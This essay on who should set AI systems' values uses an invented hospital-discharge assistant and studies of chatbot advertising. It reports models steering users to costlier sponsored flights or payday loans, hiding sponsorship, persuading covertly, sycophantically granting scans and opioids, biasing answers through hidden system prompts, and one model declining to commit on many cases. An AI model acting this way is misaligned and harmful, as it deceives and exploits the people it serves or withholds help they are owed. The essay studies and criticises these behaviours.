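Language models can disagree about whether a patient is ready to go home. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* (Landon, Savage and colleagues, 2025) describes a 67-year-old man recovering from pneumonia and eager to leave the hospital. His creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, had risen slightly since the day before. The researchers put the case to six models five times each. Three models favored discharge and three favored waiting. Four gave the same answer every time, and the other two each gave a different answer once. Two OpenAI models gave opposite answers, so choosing a vendor would not have determined the recommendation. The researchers ran the test in March and April 2025 and gave the models only a few lines about the patient. But physicians also disagree about such cases,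 and a better model wouldn't necessarily end the disagreement.

The rest of this example is invented. A hospital's assistant reads the records each morning and advises which patients can leave. One of them is a 79-year-old woman with pneumonia and a similar kidney result.

| Layer | Who chose | What they wanted | Effect on this patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Vendor | No hidden safety concerns | The assistant mentions her kidney result and suggests another test |
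| Prediction target | Technical staff | An outcome that the hospital's records capture reliably | Her score is her risk of returning to this hospital within 30 days, 16% |
| Threshold and system prompt | Managers | Free beds | The assistant recommends discharge below 20%, where the limit used to be 10% |
| Decision on the ward | Nurse, within the managers' override rule | A patient who can cope at home | The nurse knows that she lives alone, up three flights of stairs |

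The screen therefore recommends discharge today, with a note about her kidneys underneath.

Suppose the managers had also told the assistant to leave out minor test results that might delay a discharge. If the vendor's training is firm enough, the assistant will still include a sentence about them. The vendor then controls that sentence, but the managers' threshold still determines the recommendation above it. The managers could also look for a less cautious model. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* compared three models on 67 patients with unruptured brain aneurysms. When the prompt was written in the voice of an anxious patient, Claude declined to commit in 13 cases, while ChatGPT declined in at most one case under any wording.

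The technical staff's choice of target decided this case, although they had no opinion about beds. A patient who dies at home or goes to another hospital counts as a success because she never returns. If the target had included deaths and admissions elsewhere, this patient's score might have been 23%, and she would have stayed in the hospital under the same threshold. By the earlier threshold formula, the managers now treat a return as four times as bad as an unneeded day in bed, instead of nine times. They may not realize that the calculation leaves out deaths at home.

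The nurse decides last and can undo all of this for one patient. If a short note is enough to hold a discharge, her judgment prevails. If she has to phone the bed manager and defend the delay, she will probably do it for this woman but not for every doubtful case, so the managers' threshold will decide most close cases.

The managers' aim serves more than their own interests, because a free bed goes to someone waiting in the emergency department, whom the nurse on this ward never sees. The managers could also give the patient's wishes more weight by adding an instruction to the system prompt, which the patient can't do herself. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), for example, uses a system prompt that tells a clinical assistant to include any stated patient preferences in its reasoning and to report whether they influenced the recommendation.

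### When the deployer's interest conflicts with the user's

It is hard to measure whose interest prevails in a discharge decision, because people disagree about the right answer. Advertising is easier to test, since the cheaper of two similar flights is usually better for the customer. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) recounts that on January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced a test of ads in ChatGPT for some American users. OpenAI promised to label the ads and keep them separate from the answers. Researchers have since tested what happens when a company puts the promotion into the answer itself.

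Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 models the role of a booking assistant. The system prompt encouraged the model to favor certain airlines, without requiring it. A customer then asked for a flight, and the model could recommend a sponsored one or a cheaper one that was not sponsored. The sponsored flight cost about twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rates for five of the newer models were:

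| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% |

The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed well-off (64% on average) than to those who seemed poor (49%). A model that did well on one measure could do badly on another. When customers asked to book a particular flight and Claude 4.5 Opus brought up a sponsored alternative, it failed to disclose the sponsorship at least 95% of the time.

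View from the Wing, a travel blog, objects in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* that the study shows only that models follow instructions, which it considers good for safety, and that the cheapest flight isn't always the best. A richer customer might well pay more for a better airline, but the researchers drew the sponsors at random in each trial, so better airlines can't explain the overall preference for sponsored flights. Obedience doesn't explain all the results either. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, in many cases above 90% of the time. A company that sincerely tried to put its customers first by giving those two models this instruction could have achieved the opposite.

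Customers can sometimes protect themselves easily, if they think to ask for a neutral comparison table. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average. When the customer first asked for the table, the rate fell to 1%, and the two OpenAI models stopped recommending the sponsored flight altogether.

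Most people don't notice when a system favors sponsored products, judging by an experiment with 2,012 participants. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked frequent readers to choose an e-book from a real catalog and secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search page and others used a chatbot running on one of five models. The researchers then asked whether the system had favored any books, and which ones. They scored each person by the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed nothing.

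| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked sponsored books higher | 22% | 3% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, in neutral words | 27% | 4% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61% | 18% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 35% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 41% | 10% |

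Neither the labels nor the choice of model made a statistically significant difference to what people chose, although the five models included recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. By contrast, models differed widely in the flight study, where the prompt only hinted at what the company wanted. The tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion, but a vendor's values may matter most when the deployer's instructions are vague.

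The stakes in the book study were small. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those a chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the rest. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5% more of them took the dollar. The stakes would be higher with medical advice. Crossman, Weng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Advertising and large language models* that advertising through these models may influence which clinicians and treatments patients choose, though the flight and book experiments don't test that.

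### Instructions that users cannot see

An organization can also change a system's answers without any commercial motive, by telling the model who the user is. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the placement of that information matters. In one condition, the system prompt told the model that it was talking to, for instance, a socialist. In another, the user's own message said "I am a socialist." The study covered 50 demographic groups and six models released in 2024 by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

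In the first experiment, each model described all 50 groups to each kind of user, and software scored how negative the descriptions were. For each group, the researchers subtracted the least negative score from the most negative one, then averaged the differences. A larger average means that the descriptions depend more on who is reading. In five of the six models, the average was larger when the system prompt, rather than the user's message, said who the user was. In GPT-4o mini, it was about the same. The difference was greatest in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the user's message mentioned being a socialist, the model described centrists neutrally, as people who draw on ideas from both sides. When the system prompt supplied the same fact, the model wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo" and so perpetuate exploitation.

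In the second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, such as allocating an organ for transplant. In one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the patients A, B, C, D when the user's message said the user was Black. When the system prompt said so instead, it answered in imitation dialect and ranked them A, C, B, D. Four patients make six pairs, and the two lists agree on the order of five. The study's measure, Kendall's tau, is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total. Here it is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67, compared with 1 for identical lists. In five of the six models, naming the user's group in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the baseline than naming it in the user's message.

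The two conditions differed in wording as well as position. The system prompt told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", but the user's message did not. That instruction may account for much of the difference in results, so the study is weaker evidence about placement than its title suggests. It is still good evidence of how much a deployer can change a model's answers with an instruction the user never sees.

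A hospital might add a patient's age or religion to the prompt to make the advice fit her better. If this biased the answers, few people could find out why. Neumann and colleagues point out that each company in the supply chain usually sees only the instructions it wrote. Users see none of them. The bias would also be harder to notice than Grok's answers about South Africa, because a slightly different ranking of patients looks like ordinary advice.

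### Who should choose

Saying that a system should serve its user is incomplete even when only one person is involved. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes what people ask for from what they prefer, what is good for them, and what is morally right. A patient who is eager to go home may be better off staying in the hospital. In the simulated emergency visits of *SycoEval-EM* (2026), models gave in to patients' requests for CT scans 44% of the time and for opioids 27% of the time. An unnecessary scan exposes a patient to radiation and can lead to further procedures.

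Gabriel argues that because people hold different and reasonable beliefs about value, the task is to find a fair way of selecting principles they can live with, rather than to discover the true moral theory and build it into machines. This leaves open who has the right to select those principles.

#### A floor set by vendors

Asking for a comparison table helps a customer choosing between two flights, but not someone in financial trouble whose chatbot promotes payday loans, which are short-term loans at very high cost. In the tests by Maier and colleagues, the ten open-weight models promoted such lenders to distressed users in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. Maier and colleagues conclude that safety training is the only remaining remedy, which is an argument for limits that deployers can't remove. Such limits protect people in every deployment, including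 those that no regulator will ever inspect. They also seem feasible, since Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the loans at most 1% of the time in the original study, while every other model tested did so at least 60% of the time.

The main objection is that nobody elected the vendors. A few companies would set moral limits for hospitals and police forces in many countries, and could change them when it suited them. Park's stakeholder rankings suggest that training already favors some groups over others without anyone's agreement. Supporters can reply that a floor need only cover conduct that hardly anyone would defend, and that vendors' published rules already separate fixed limits from defaults that customers may change. I find this convincing for predatory loans, but it doesn't help with the discharge threshold, where reasonable people would choose different numbers.

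#### Decisions by those who answer for them

The Pentagon took the opposite position when it demanded the right to use Claude for every lawful purpose. On this view, the law sets the limits, and the organization responsible for the result makes the remaining choices. A hospital, for example, knows how many beds it has and who is waiting for them, and its patients can sue it. Companies are also responsible for what their chatbots tell people. Wu and colleagues cite Air Canada, which had to honor a refund policy its chatbot had made up. They want websites, as well as model providers, to be accountable for the websites' chatbots, because most models can be steered toward the user's interests.

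But an organization rarely has to answer for harm that nobody notices. Fewer than one in four participants in the book study reported any bias when a chatbot was persuading them, and a patient sent home too early won't know that someone raised a threshold. Supporters can reply that this is a reason to require better records and outside audits, and that giving the choice to a vendor wouldn't help because the vendor is even further from the patient. The reply works only if somebody checks the records. Otherwise, the organization has the authority but little of the responsibility that was supposed to justify it.

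#### The duties of a profession

Physicians are expected to put their patients' welfare before personal gain, and lawyers must do the same for their clients. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) proposes extending this duty of loyalty to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Because software is not a legal person and has no money to pay damages, the duty would fall on the companies that develop and deploy it. They would have to disclose commercial ties, avoid steering users toward their own products against the users' interests, use the data only for the task unless the user agrees to more, and get consent before certain high-stakes actions.

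In *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, the Open Markets Institute would accept an alternative in which users at least understand when an agent works for a corporation. Genasci Smith and colleagues think disclosure is not enough, because users can't see the options the agent passed over. The book study supports their view, since more than half of the people given a warning and labels still chose a sponsored book.

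Companies may object that loyalty is too hard to define for a system they don't fully understand. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* argues that this is a reason not to deploy the agent, rather than a reason not to regulate it. Experiments suggest that loyalty is partly trainable. In *Loyal Agents* (2026), training made small models 31 to 44 percentage points less likely, in single exchanges, to leak information the other side could exploit. But *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tested 13 models and found a trade-off between leaking a client's information and refusing too much, which neither of its proposed remedies avoided.

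The proposed duty also would not cover the hospital patient, because it protects the user who delegates a task to the agent, and the user of the discharge assistant is the nurse. The patient would still depend on the nurse's professional duty and the hospital's existing obligations to patients.

#### A say for the people affected

The people who suffer from a system's mistakes have a strong claim to help decide which mistakes it should avoid. They may weigh those mistakes differently from experts, as Wynants and colleagues noted of patients and physicians. Gabriel's concern with fair selection lends some support to including them, though it doesn't by itself require a vote.

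The philosopher John Rawls proposed a well-known test of fairness: choose a rule without knowing which position you will occupy. Someone setting the discharge threshold this way could turn out to be the woman with three flights of stairs, or a man waiting overnight in the emergency department for her bed. The test rules out a threshold that serves only the hospital's finances, or only the patients who already have beds. It doesn't produce a single number, because people would still choose differently depending on how cautious they are. A hospital could ask a panel of former patients to choose from the thresholds that remain.

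Critics will say that patients lack the time and technical knowledge, and that a few volunteers can't represent everyone. The knowledge problem seems manageable, because a panel could choose from a table of likely outcomes, as the clinicians in Toronto do, without understanding the model. Representation is harder, and careful selection would solve only part of the problem. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's warning that people with few opportunities may learn to want less than they deserve. A panel of such people might accept poor care, which is a reason to also set a minimum standard that the panel can't waive.

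### Patients, drivers and suspects

Patients, drivers and suspects usually don't configure the systems used on them, so they depend on someone else having a reason to act for them. Patients are in the best position of the three because the nurse or physician sees them in person, has a professional duty to them, and may know things that the record doesn't contain. Managers also have some reason to protect patients, because courts and regulators can hold the hospital responsible, but a shortage of beds is a more immediate pressure. The vendor's customer is the hospital rather than the patient. Technical staff seldom meet patients, and that distance can easily become an excuse for leaving questions of value to others, as the Dutch data professionals did.

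Drivers have no such frontline expert. An officer who searches license plate data sees a plate and a location, and the driver may never learn of the search. Managers probably have the most reason to act, because they answer to elected officials. Mountain View's officials did act, but only after a news outlet's records request helped expose the problem. The cameras also recorded the plates of drivers from other towns, who could not vote in Mountain View.

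Suspects are in the worst position. The vendor sells to the police, the technical staff and managers work for them, and the officer who edits an AI-written report may want it to support the arrest. Officers have legal duties toward suspects, including a duty to report truthfully, but they don't owe them the loyalty a physician owes a patient. The defense lawyer has the best reason to act, but belongs to none of the four groups and has no access to the settings. California requires the AI's first draft to be kept, which gives the lawyer something to check. This requirement doesn't help someone whom the police watch because of a risk score but never charge, since that person has no lawyer looking at the case.
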